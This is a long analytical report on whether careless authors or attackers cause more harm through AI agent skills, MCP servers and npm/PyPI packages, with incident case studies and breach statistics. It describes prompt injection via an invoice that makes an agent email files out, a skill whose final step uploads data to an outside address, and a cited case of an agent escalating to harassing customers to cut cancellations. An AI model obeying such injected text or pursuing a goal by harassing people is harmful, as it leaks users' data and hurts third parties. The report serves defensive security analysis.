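# Carelessness and Malice as Sources of Harm in AI Agent Extensions

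## What agents install and where it comes from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function that the surrounding software, called the host, offers to the model, such as reading a file, running a command, or sending a message. The host gives the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model writes a call to one of them, and the host executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before its next step. This repeats until the model answers the user instead of calling another tool.

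An extension is a third-party component that people install to add abilities to a host program, such as an agent. Phone apps and browser add-ons are also extensions. Most extensions come from a registry, an online catalogue that lists components by name so that a short command can fetch them.

The oldest kind of extension agents use is the package, a bundle of ready-made code that other programs import. Agents that write software install packages as they work, much as human programmers do.

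A skill is a folder of written instructions. It usually has a file named SKILL.md that contains a name, a description and a procedure for some task, and it may also include scripts or reference documents (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*). *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) collected 48,682 skills from the registry ClawHub in March 2026 and found that 44.3% included executable code, while the rest were plain language.

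An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) explains that the host copies the server's tool descriptions into the model's context and then executes whichever calls the model selects. The descriptions therefore affect what the model does, as well as documenting the tools.

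### A calculator skill, from upload to use

Suppose a developer writes a skill that adds up amounts of money. The skill's folder holds a SKILL.md file and a short Python script. According to the description, the agent should use the skill for sums and totals. The instructions tell the agent to collect the figures, pass them to the script as an expression such as 120 + 45.50, and report the result.

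The developer publishes the folder on ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, this takes a login and one command. ClawHub confirms that the account may publish under the chosen owner name, validates the files and metadata, and stores the release as pending. It then runs automated security checks on the stored copy. Users cannot find or install the calculator until the checks finish. ClawHub does not publish it if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out. Otherwise the calculator appears in the catalogue as version 1.0.0, and later changes go out under the next version number.

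A skill's listing now shows its owner, version history, download count and audit. The audit has two labels that are easy to confuse. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the risk level rates how much power a release has when used as intended, and the audit status indicates how the user should respond. A non-malicious skill that posts to a user's accounts can show medium risk and the status "Review". OpenClaw also warns that a pass does not guarantee safety.

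Installing the calculator copies the folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, point out that the user approves only this copying. From then on the skill runs in the agent's existing session, with the agent's shell (the program that executes typed commands), files, network access and credentials.

The skill format, which Mintlify documents, saves space in the context by loading in three levels, starting with the name and description. The rest loads only when the skill is relevant. When the user asks for the total of the invoices in a folder, the model matches the request to the calculator, loads the full instructions and runs the script. The script runs with the user's permissions, and the same disk may hold tax returns, keys to an employer's servers, and passwords that other programs read from the machine's settings,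 none of which the script needs to add up invoices.

The skill format does not restrict what a skill can do either. An author may list tools in the skill's header, but Pandey and colleagues found that in at least one major agent this list turns off the confirmation prompts for those tools and leaves every other tool available. The effective limits are set outside the skill, by the operating system, which restricts what the agent's process can do, and by the host, which controls which tools exist and when to ask the user. Xiong and Zhang (2026) conclude in *After the Party*, a study of ClawHub's growth, that identical skill text can therefore carry different capabilities on different machines. The calculator is nearly harmless on a machine that holds only the invoices and has no network connection, but considerably less so on an administrator's laptop.

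### Privilege, vulnerability, exploit and prompt injection

A program's privilege is what it has permission to do, including which files it may read or change, which commands it may run, and which accounts it may act for. The calculator has the agent's privilege, which is usually the same as the user's.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody make a program do what its author did not intend. Suppose the developer took a shortcut and passed the arithmetic expression to a Python function that runs any text as code. The script would correctly return 165.50 for 120 + 45.50, but it would also run code that opens a password file. The developer meant no harm and may never learn of the mistake, because ordinary sums come out right.

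An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. For example, a supplier's spreadsheet could contain a command in a cell that a hurried reader would mistake for an amount. When the agent copies the cell into the expression, the command runs. How much the attacker gains depends on the script's privileges, so a script that can reach only the invoices would give the attacker only those.

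Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, written to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The model receives the user's request, the skill's procedure and the contents of the invoices as one body of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts it should treat as instructions. If an invoice contains a line asking the agent to email the whole folder to some address, the agent may do so, even if the calculator and the rest of the code have no faults.

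Malicious instructions can also come from the skill itself. Yang and colleagues describe a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. The skill needs no script to leak the data. An attacker could publish such a skill from the start, or steal an honest developer's login and add the upload step in a minor update.

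A calculator can also cause harm when nobody involved is malicious. If the script rounds each amount to whole dollars before adding, the user pays the wrong sum.

### What the stores check and what they let through

Stores for extensions differ in who may publish, what somebody checks, and what an installed component may touch.

npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, let anyone with an account publish at no charge. No person reads a package before it goes live. Checking is mostly automated and often comes after release, when scanners and security firms examine new uploads and the registries remove what proves hostile. Kraishan lists the guardrails that such registries built up over about a decade: signing, provenance attestation (a verifiable record of where and how somebody built a package) and automated malware review. The third respect is where they are loosest.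 A package has no list of permissions. It runs as ordinary code with the privileges of whoever uses it, and an npm package can include a script that runs during installation, before anyone has used the package for anything. Agents inherit all of this directly, because many MCP servers are themselves npm or PyPI packages.

Browser extension stores, such as Google's Chrome Web Store and Mozilla's add-on site for Firefox, also accept publishers from the general public, though Google charges a small registration fee. Google reviews extensions before listing them, using automated checks and some human review. Mozilla uses automated validation and human review, which may come after publication. The main difference from packages is that an extension must declare its permissions and the browser enforces them, so an extension cannot ordinarily read the disk or run programs. These permissions can still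 be very broad. An extension allowed to read and change data on every website can read the user's mail and bank pages. Because browsers update extensions automatically, a new owner or someone who steals the publisher's account can also send an update to existing users without their having to approve it.

Mobile app stores are the strictest of the four. Apple and Google require developers to enrol, identify themselves and pay, and both companies review apps before release. The phone's operating system keeps each app in a sandbox, where it can see its own files but not those of other apps, and asks the user before granting access to things like the camera or contacts. Pandey and colleagues recount that studies of Android apps and browser extensions repeatedly found developers asking for more access than their products needed, though an app still had to request access to get it.

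Agent marketplaces are open to publishers, as package registries are, but their components mix code with persuasive text. The unofficial guide *ClawHub* says that publishing in that store requires a GitHub account at least 14 days old. The store's checks have tightened within the year. In May 2026 OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* described a store open to publishing, with scans, user reports and bans. Pandey and colleagues, who scanned skills there in July and August, found no mandatory review before publication in its documentation. By late November ClawHub was holding every release until it passed the store's checks. It also refuses topic labels such as "verified" and "official", which publishers might otherwise give themselves.

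Other marketplaces handle scanning differently. Yang and colleagues found that skills.sh relies on scanners hosted by three outside firms, and that SkillsMP and skills.rest don't scan the skills they list. Pandey and colleagues cite SkillsMP documentation that describes a scan at installation, which is compatible with that finding because installation happens after listing.

The official MCP Registry holds even less, since it stores only metadata about servers and the code is hosted elsewhere, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. Kraishan notes that its records omit the definitions of a server's tools, so they don't show when a tool's behavior changes. An installed skill can access whatever the agent's session can, and a server running on the user's machine can access the user's files and credentials.

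### How large the agent marketplaces are

ClawHub grew very fast in the spring of 2026 and more slowly afterwards. Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 listings for 20 March, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. The latest figure is the 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues crawled for their November paper. These counts don't form a consistent series because they were made in different ways. Another March collection, of 48,682 skills, came from the registry's public Git mirror, whereas Xiong and Zhang reconstructed their much lower March figure from surviving records.

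Yang and colleagues report that SkillsMP had indexed over four million skill files by autumn 2026. That count overstates the number of distinct skills, because people copy skills freely between repositories. Pandey and colleagues cite a study from March 2026 that found 238,180 unique skills across three platforms and GitHub.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) project opened its official registry of MCP servers as a preview in September 2025, and Kraishan found 21,643 servers there in August 2026. Independent directories list more. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), published in October, collected servers from 17 marketplaces. One of them, MCP World, run by the Chinese company Baidu, had 45,340 servers.

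A bad skill can do harm only if someone installs it, and downloads are spread unevenly across skills. Xiong and Zhang found that on ClawHub in June, the most popular tenth of skills accounted for 46.93% of all downloads, while half of all skills had 515 downloads or fewer.

### Careless authors or deliberate attackers

Do careless authors or deliberate attackers cause more real damage? Real damage means loss that a person or organisation suffered, such as stolen money, leaked records, deleted files or days of repair. A researcher's demonstration that a calculator extension could leak passwords does not count, though the flaw may be worth fixing.

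The available evidence alone rarely shows whether a harm came from carelessness or malice. *Trust No Skill*, a report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, observes that when a skill does something its description does not mention, the mismatch alone does not reveal whether the developer was careless or hostile. Some harms also need both, as when a criminal exploits an honest author's shortcut, so any count of harms by cause depends on a rule for sorting them.

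Whether harm comes from malice or carelessness matters because the two call for different work. A store can counter hostile components by verifying publishers, scanning for hostile code, protecting accounts from theft and removing bad listings quickly. These measures don't fix a calculator whose well-meaning author lets it run any text as code. That requires someone to review code for flaws, tell authors about them, get fixed versions onto users' machines and choose safer defaults. Such work does little against an author who wants the flaw there. Restricting what a component can access helps in both cases but makes components less convenient, and someone has to decide how much convenience to give up.

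Stores are already choosing whether to focus on malice or carelessness, even if they haven't measured the harm from each. ClawHub blocks releases in which its checks find malicious content. OpenClaw's *Security* directs people who find flaws in a skill's own code to report them to the skill's publisher, not through ClawHub's advisory channel. This division makes sense if attackers do most of the damage and publishers respond to reports, but if most losses begin with honest mistakes that nobody fixes, the store is focusing on the smaller source of harm.

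A company that runs agents faces the same decision but has different tools. It cannot vet every publisher in a public registry, but it can decide which skills its staff install, how quickly updates arrive and which passwords an agent can reach. To divide its effort between flawed and hostile skills, it needs to know how often each kind causes a loss and how large the loss is. Counting the skills of each kind is not enough, because attackers may never exploit a flaw and users may never install a hostile skill. Skill registries on this scale date only from 2026, so much of the evidence has to come from the older stores.

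## Sorting harms by cause and choosing what to count

Comparing careless authors with attackers requires a rule for deciding which of them caused a given harm. Researchers built such rules for ordinary software long before agents existed. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) sorts 50 documented flaws, most of them in operating systems, by how each one got into its program. Some were inadvertent, meaning that a programmer made a mistake, such as failing to check an input. Others were malicious, meaning that somebody inserted them to do harm. A third group came with features that programmers added on purpose for honest reasons, such as a remote connection for repairs that an intruder might later find.

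Landwehr and colleagues sorted their 50 cases by cause because accidents and deliberate harm call for different defences, which is also true for extension stores. Of the cases, 32 were inadvertent, eight were intentional but not malicious, and ten were malicious. They warned against treating these proportions as typical, because they had chosen the cases for variety from those others had already published.

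Ten years later, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues including Landwehr, also separated malicious faults from non-malicious ones. It divided the non-malicious faults into mistakes, which people make without noticing, and bad decisions, which people make on purpose without realising the consequences. Bad decisions usually come from a trade-off, as when a developer accepts weaker protection to make a program faster, cheaper or easier to use. The calculator skill that runs any text as code could be either a mistake or a bad decision. Its author may not have known what the function does, or may have known and assumed that only trusted people would type in sums.

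Avižienis and colleagues note that a vulnerability can be malicious or innocent, and so can the outside event that triggers it. Someone sorting harms therefore has to consider the vulnerable component and the trigger separately.

### Two questions and four cases

For any harm, ask whether the component's author meant harm, and whether anyone hostile triggered it.

An extension published to do damage is a planted component. What triggers the damage doesn't affect this classification, since an innocent user usually sets it off just by running the extension.

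If the author meant no harm but somebody else did, the category depends on whether that person changed the extension. If an attacker put hostile code into it, usually through a stolen account or build system, the case is a hijacked component. If the attacker left the extension unchanged and took advantage of a careless mistake in it, the case is an exploited flaw.

If nobody involved was hostile, the result is harm without an attacker. The calculator skill can end up in any of the four cases.

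| Case | Did the author mean harm? | Did anyone hostile trigger it? | Calculator example | Defences that address it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted component | Yes | Makes no difference | The author publishes a calculator that uploads the user's invoices | Checks on publishers and new releases, fast removal |
| Hijacked component | No | Yes, by changing the extension | A thief logs in as the author and adds an upload step | Account protection, a delay before updates |
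| Exploited flaw | No | Yes, by using a mistake in it | A supplier hides a command in a spreadsheet cell, and the script runs it | Code review, fixes that reach users |
| Harm without an attacker | No | No | The script rounds each amount, and the user pays the wrong sum | Testing, safer defaults, backups |

One harm can involve several components, and each must be classified separately. Landwehr and colleagues give the example of a malicious program that smuggles out secrets through a channel the system's designers created by accident. Classifying the two causes does not determine how much of the loss to attribute to each, which requires weighing them.

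### Who was careless

The store, the user and the agent can be careless, as well as the author. A store is careless if it publishes releases without checks it could easily have run. A user is careless if they give a calculator access to a company's servers, or don't install the author's fix for a known flaw. Failing to install fixes is common. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study of security incidents by the telecoms company Verizon, found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use. The median time to a full fix was 43 days.

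How much care is enough depends on where a system is used. Landwehr and colleagues asked whether letting users install their own programs is a flaw. They thought it was plainly unsafe in an air traffic control system, but that forbidding the owner of a personal computer to do it would be ridiculous. Similarly, letting an agent install skills freely may be fine on a hobbyist's spare laptop and negligent on a machine that holds customer records.

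An agent can cause harm even when there is no attacker and every extension works as its author intended. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a company tells to reduce cancellations. It discovers that guilt-laden messages keep customers from leaving, and escalates until it is harassing them. Another agent, badly set up to watch prices, overwhelms another company's service with requests. In both cases, the person who set the goal or chose the tools may have been careless, but the extensions' authors are not to blame.

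Chocron and colleagues sort harms by the intent of the agent's operator, because they want to trace harmful agents back to the accounts that run them. They therefore class prompt injection as unintentional harm if the operator is honest. Under the two questions above, it counts as an exploited flaw, because a hostile person wrote the injected text. Both classifications are reasonable for their purposes, but anyone who adds up figures from different studies has to check whose intent each study recorded.

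### Three npm incidents

Three well-known incidents on the npm registry look similar on the surface. In each, a small package that many others relied on suddenly caused trouble.

In March 2016 the messaging company Kik wanted the package name "kik", which belonged to the developer Azer Koçulu. He refused to give it up, the package registry npm transferred it anyway, and he removed all his packages in protest. One of them was left-pad, eleven lines of code that add characters to the start of a piece of text until it reaches a set length. Thousands of projects relied on it, mostly without their developers knowing, because other packages imported it. The automated builds that assemble these projects failed when npm could no longer supply left-pad. npm restored it about two hours later and afterwards limited authors' power to remove packages that others use.

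Koçulu meant to leave npm, and nothing suggests that he meant to break strangers' software. Developers triggered the failures by running ordinary builds. The harm had no attacker, and in the terms of Avižienis and colleagues the removal was a bad decision rather than a mistake. Much of the carelessness was npm's, since it let one person withdraw code that thousands of others needed. Developers who kept no copies of the packages they relied on share some of it. A scanner would have found no problem in the package, because its eleven lines of code were fine.

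In the event-stream incident of 2018, an attacker used a popular package to target bitcoin wallets. Dominic Tarr had written event-stream, a package for handling flows of data. He no longer used it, but it still had roughly two million downloads a week. A stranger with the username right9ctrl offered to maintain it, and Tarr handed over the publishing rights. In September right9ctrl made event-stream import another package, flatmap-stream, which was harmless at the time. In October a new version of flatmap-stream appeared with encrypted code that could decrypt itself only during the build of Copay, BitPay's bitcoin wallet app. The code got into the finished app and tried to steal the keys of wallets with large balances. Developers discovered it in November, and BitPay told Copay users to move their money to new wallets.

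Event-stream was a hijacked component, because Tarr meant no harm and a hostile person changed his package. Flatmap-stream was a planted component, because someone published it to carry out the theft. Counting packages therefore gives one of each type, while counting incidents gives a single attack. Stronger login protection would not have helped, since Tarr gave away the publishing rights willingly. If anyone was careless, it was Tarr, for trusting a stranger, and npm, for leaving users to discover that the package had changed hands.

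The attacker in the colors.js incident was the package's own author, Marak Squires. Programs used colors.js to print coloured text, and it had more than 20 million downloads a week. Squires had complained publicly that large companies were using his work without paying. In January 2022 he published a version with an endless loop that printed the word "LIBERTY" and then streams of garbled characters. Programs that picked up the new version hung, including a development kit from Amazon. Users recovered by going back to an earlier version.

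Squires wrote the loop to disrupt the programs that imported it, so the author meant harm and the release was planted. But the package had been legitimate for years, and people who installed it earlier had chosen well. It therefore makes sense to apply the two questions to a particular release, and to ask what the author intended when publishing it. Nobody stole an account, so checking the publisher's identity would have confirmed that the release came from Squires. Users who kept to a fixed version number, or waited a few days before updating, avoided the problem.

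The left-pad and colors.js incidents are more alike than their labels suggest, since both authors' protests broke other people's software. They fall into different categories because Squires added disruptive code to colors.js, whereas Koçulu withdrew left-pad. If Koçulu knew how many builds would fail and wanted them to, left-pad would belong in the same category as colors.js.

### Where the sorting becomes doubtful

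Intent is often invisible, as Unit 42 observed of skills that do things their descriptions omit. Landwehr and colleagues admitted that "characterizing intention is tricky" but expected analysts to manage in practice, remarking that nobody is likely to write a Trojan horse (a program that pretends to be useful while abusing its user's access) by accident. That expectation was fair for viruses and hidden passwords, but it is weaker for a skill such as the spreadsheet summariser, because a developer who never thought about privacy might also have written its upload step. Software that classifies skills by intent has the same problem.

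Attackers can also imitate mistakes. A missing input check looks the same whether the programmer forgot it or left it out to exploit the gap later, and a programmer who knows how reviewers work can choose a flaw that passes for an oversight. Counting every ambiguous flaw as careless therefore undercounts malice by an unknown amount, while counting every undisclosed behaviour as hostile overcounts it.

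Some data collection is legal but unwelcome. Suppose a browser extension records the pages a user visits and sells the record, and its author discloses this only deep in the privacy policy. The author acts on purpose, may be breaking no law, and would deny meaning harm, though many users would object if they knew. A workable test is whether the author took steps to keep users from noticing. If so, the extension belongs with the planted components. Collection that the author announces plainly at installation is better listed separately, so that readers who disagree can move it to another category.

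Company insiders are similarly hard to classify. The full report of Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) covers 766 breaches in which people misused access they legitimately had, and convenience was a motive in 60% of them. A typical example is an employee who emails company files to a personal account to work from home. The employee breaks the rules deliberately, but only to get the work done. Under the two questions, this counts as harm without an attacker, although readers who see the heading "Privilege Misuse" might assume that these people were thieves.

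The safest way to handle doubtful cases is to mark them as unknown and calculate the totals twice, once counting them all as careless and once counting them all as hostile. If both calculations lead to the same decision, the intent behind the doubtful cases does not affect it.

### Four things to count

Once each harm has been assigned a cause, someone must choose how to measure harm. Four measures are in common use: the number of bad components, their exposure (how many users or machines have them installed), the number of incidents in which a real party suffered damage, and the size of the losses. The choice can reverse the answer to whether carelessness or malice does more harm, as some invented figures for a skill store show.

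| Measure | Hostile skills | Careless skills |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 50 | 1,500 |
| Exposure (installations) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of installations that end in harm | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Realised incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Average loss | $5,000 | $500 |
| Total loss | $500,000 | $50,000 |

Carelessness leads malice by 30 to 1 in components and by 1,000 to 1 in exposure. The two are equal in incidents, and malice leads by 10 to 1 in losses. The conversion rate in the third row accounts for most of this reversal, and it is the figure that stores and researchers are least likely to have.

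Each measure narrows the one before it. A scanner flags some components, and reviewers confirm that some of those are bad. People install only some of the bad ones, only some of the installations are triggered, and only some of those do damage. Avižienis and colleagues give a general explanation for this narrowing. A fault stays dormant until some input activates it, so the calculator's unsafe function could stay dormant through thousands of invoices. Once active, a fault produces an error, meaning a wrong value or state inside the system. The error may still have no effect if the program overwrites it or never uses it, and it becomes a failure only if it reaches the user.

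**Components.** Counting bad components takes little effort, because a scanner can read a whole store overnight. The main problem is false alarms, even with a good scanner. Suppose 50 of a store's 10,000 skills are hostile, and a scanner catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It will flag 45 hostile skills and 199 others, so fewer than one in five flagged skills is hostile. Reporting all 244 as malicious would give nearly five times the true number. The count also doesn't reflect how many people installed each skill.

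**Exposure.** Weighting each component by its installations accounts for how widely it is used, but download counts are a poor measure of how many people are exposed. Automated builds download the same package repeatedly, and some downloads go to machines that never run the code. In the extreme case of event-stream, the package was downloaded millions of times, but the hostile code was built to act inside a single app. Installation counts would also miss the harm from left-pad, which came from the package's absence rather than from a bad installation.

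Realised incidents are closer to what a defender cares about, but records of them are uneven. Extortion gangs announce their victims, whereas someone who sends a file to the wrong address may never notice, or may fix it quietly. Catalogues of agent incidents have the same weakness. It can also be unclear whether any harm occurred. Verizon notes that security researchers usually discover the data stores left open on the internet by mistake, and that nobody knows how often someone else copied the data first.

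Money lost is the best measure in principle, but a few huge cases dominate it, so the total for either cause depends heavily on whether one of them happened to fall in the period. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, built a statistical model of US data breaches in which neither the number nor the size of breaches was growing. Even so, the total number of exposed records jumped by 282% in 17.6% of the simulated year-to-year changes. A jump of that size in one year's losses from attacks is therefore weak evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent or more damaging.

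### What data-breach records show

Breach records are useful for trying out these choices because their compilers already separate errors from attacks. They cover organisations of every kind, not extensions specifically, but go back much further than any records on agents.

Edwards and colleagues used a public list of US breaches from 2005 to September 2015 and kept the 2,253 for which the number of exposed records was available. They labelled 1,412 negligent and 781 malicious, but the median malicious breach exposed 3,141 records, about eight times the 383 exposed by the median negligent one.

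Multiplying the number of breaches of each kind by their median size is a poor way to estimate total records lost, because the median reflects a typical breach and most of the records were lost in unusually large ones. The method gives about 540,000 records for negligence and 2.5 million for malice, but the largest breach in the data, the theft of 130 million card numbers from Heartland Payment Systems, was more than fifty times the size of the malice total. Among breaches of at least 500,000 records, Edwards and colleagues counted more negligent ones (121) than malicious ones (93).

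Estimating a breach's cost from the number of records exposed adds more uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues tried a flat cost of $201 per record and a formula in which cost rises with the number of records raised to the power 0.7584, so that doubling the records adds about 69% to the cost. The typical malicious breach costs eight times as much as the typical negligent one at the flat rate, but only about five times as much under the formula. They estimated that all breaches over the following three years would cost $8.9 billion to $179 billion at the flat rate, and $3.87 billion to $19.9 billion under the formula.

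The sorting rule matters even more than the cost model. The negligent group includes 627 cases of a "lost, discarded or stolen" portable device. Because a thief is hostile, a stolen, unprotected laptop looks like an exploited flaw under the two questions. If all 627 had been thefts, moving them to the malicious group would leave 785 negligent breaches and 1,408 malicious ones, almost exactly the reverse of the published split. The true number of thefts must be lower, since some people lost their laptops, but this one category is large enough to decide which cause accounts for more breaches.

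Verizon attributed 25% of breaches to miscellaneous errors in its 2024 report, 12% in 2025 and 8% (1,750 of 22,624) in 2026. Yet the 2026 report also says that errors caused slightly more breaches than the year before. Their share probably fell because Verizon had expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns, which added thousands of attacks to the total.

Reporting rules probably affect the split too. Verizon attributed 44% of breaches in public administration to insiders, and misdirected mail was a leading cause. Among small and medium-sized businesses, the figure was zero. Small firms probably also send files to the wrong person but seldom have to report it. Verizon cautions that reporting requirements differ between industries.

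IBM's breakdown is very different. According to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), IBM attributed 55% of breaches to malicious attacks, 23% to human error and 22% to IT failures. The 45% without an attacker is more than five times Verizon's share for errors. IBM studies a group of breached companies, while Verizon pools cases from investigators, insurers, police and public sources, and neither uses a random sample of all incidents.

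Carelessness also plays a part in many of the breaches that these studies class as attacks. Among breaches not caused by error or insider misuse, Verizon found that 31% began when an attacker exploited a vulnerability, the most common way in. In most such cases an honest programmer wrote the flaw, and often the victim had not yet installed the fix. Under the two questions, these breaches count as exploited flaws, which better code or quicker repairs could have prevented, but the published tables list them simply as intrusions.

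Breach statistics leave out some harms. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if someone confirms that data reached an unauthorised party. The left-pad and colors.js incidents broke programs on many machines but leaked no data, so neither would appear in the breach totals.

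## Reading the record of npm and PyPI

The longest public record for extensions comes from npm and PyPI, where strangers have published code for other people's machines for well over a decade. Security firms count the malicious packages. Flaws in legitimate packages appear in advisories, which are public notices that list the unsafe versions and the one that fixes the problem. Nobody designed the two sets of figures to be compared, and both can make a problem look much larger than the damage it did.

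### Malicious packages and the people who install them

Sonatype, which sells tools for vetting open-source code, reports the largest numbers. It found 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. Its running total rose from 877,522 in *Open Source Malware Surges 140% in Q3* (2025) to more than 1.8 million nine months later in the *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* (2026). npm accounted for 96.6% of the packages logged in the second quarter of 2026.

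Much of this volume is repository abuse, in which someone floods a registry with automatically generated packages. One campaign, which researchers reported in November 2025 and named IndonesianFoods, published about 44,000. Sonatype itself warns that the number of packages is a poor guide to risk.

Stricter counts are far lower. Researchers at the data company Databricks counted a package as malicious only if another source, such as an advisory or an analyst's review, supported their scanner's finding. They counted roughly 5,400 malicious npm packages from December 2025 through October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. On PyPI, a scanner described in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) checked 91,949 packages over 37 days and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, or about one in every thousand checked.

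Most malicious packages reach few people. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports on 219 that a detector found on PyPI between March and June 2024, all of which PyPI's staff confirmed and removed. They had 39,420 downloads in three months, an average of 180 each. Some of those downloads came from mirrors and security scanners that copy new releases automatically, so the number of people affected was smaller. In 94.4% of the packages the attack ran during installation, so installing one was usually enough to trigger it.

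Planted packages can also survive for years. *CHASE* (2026) cites one that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight npm packages that one group had published since August 2023. A few planted packages are downloaded far more often. indexed-btree had millions of downloads before its removal, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026). Its hostile code ran only when a program used the package, so checking its installation scripts would not have revealed it.

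Hijacked packages, by contrast, reach a very large number of users, but their malicious releases are soon removed. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers published with stolen credentials. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and for 2.5 days at most where the removal time is known.

Databricks found that hijacked packages made up 7% of the malicious packages it examined and over 99% of their recorded downloads. The download share is overstated because it counts all of a package's monthly downloads, although a hijacked release is usually available for only a few hours. Hijacked packages probably still had more downloads than planted ones. The largest worm of 2026 hit packages with two billion monthly installs, or between eight and nine million in 3.1 hours, compared with 39,420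 for the 219 planted packages on PyPI. The 7% may be too low, since it comes to about 380 packages and that worm alone hit more than 430.

### How Shai-Hulud spread

An author has to prove their identity to npm to publish a new version of a package. Until late 2025, many authors did this with a classic token, a password-like string that could stay valid indefinitely. Chainguard's *npm's update to harden their supply chain, and points to consider* explains that anyone who stole such a token could publish malicious versions of its owner's packages without showing any source code.

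The worm Shai-Hulud, which appeared on npm in September 2025, automated this theft. A worm is a program that spreads copies of itself from one machine to the next. This one worked as follows:

1. A developer's computer or an automated build server installed a hijacked package, and npm ran the package's installation script, which started the worm.
2. The worm searched the machine for secrets, including npm tokens, GitHub tokens and cloud keys. It used TruffleHog, a legitimate tool that helps companies find passwords they have left in their code.
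3. It sent any npm token it found to the registry to check that the token still worked and whose it was.
4. It looked up the other packages that this person maintained.
5. It downloaded the current release of each, added its own code and an installation script, raised the version number and published the result with the stolen token.
6. Machines that installed the new version went through the same steps, now with another author's tokens at risk.

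CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported that more than 500 packages were affected. All of them had been hijacked, but ordinary carelessness made the spread possible. npm had issued tokens that didn't expire, and authors kept them on the same machines where they installed strangers' code.

The worm also copied the secrets it found to public pages on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Anyone could then use them, so harm could come much later and from people who had nothing to do with the worm. A second wave in November 2025 ran before installation instead of after, and tried to delete the user's files if it could not steal anything useful. *Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026* (Malik, 2026), a report for the security company Rubrik, links an $8.5 million theft from users of the cryptocurrency wallet Trust Wallet to Shai-Hulud.

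### The hijacks of 2026

npm revoked its classic tokens in December 2025, and attackers turned to other routes. On 31 March 2026 an attacker used the lead maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a package for sending web requests that has more than 100 million downloads a week. Malik attributes the attack to a group linked to North Korea and counts 19 affected organisations. The attackers' backdoor, a program that gives them continuing access, was still active inside a healthcare organisation in July.

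The most damaging case on PyPI was LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. Malik reports 33,000 exposed deployments and the theft of four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. TeamPCP, the criminal group responsible, also works with the makers of a ransomware program, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A bug in the program destroys larger files instead of locking them, so paying would not recover them.

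Several later hijacks abused trusted publishing, a newer method in which npm accepts releases from a project's automated build system without a stored token. On 11 May an attacker used the build system of TanStack, a popular set of tools for web developers, to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages. Publishing them took six minutes, and an outside researcher noticed within twenty, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026).

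On 1 June an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to hijack at least 32 of the company's packages, which Unit 42 says had about 80,000 weekly downloads combined. The attacker put a fake release procedure on a temporary branch, a side copy of the project's code. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reports that the resulting packages passed every control, including the signed record of where they came from. The record was accurate, since the packages did come from Red Hat's repository.

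The largest hijack began on 4 August with the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a package for storing data. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attackers added a worm based on Shai-Hulud to keyv and related packages, and that it spread to more than 430 packages. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* (2026) confirmed 1,136 malicious versions on the first day, most of which the worm published with stolen npm tokens. Some of the hijacked packages were associated with the food delivery company Deliveroo and the software company Qlik. Much less is known about what the thieves did with the credentials of the packages' users.

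Worms of this family are still appearing. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) describes another hijack in October. Santos-Grueiro's census of npm advisories, which runs from April 2023 to September 2026, lists 1,654 attacked packages but groups them into 33 incidents. Counting packages instead of incidents therefore gives a total about fifty times larger.

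### How far a careless flaw travels

Flaws spread through dependencies, as worms do, but no one has to spread them deliberately. A package usually imports other packages, which import more, and npm installs the whole chain. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped these chains for all of npm using data from 2018. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 others and 39 maintainers. Some popular packages could each affect more than 100,000 others, and 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000. Up to 40% of all packages relied on code with at least one publicly known vulnerability.

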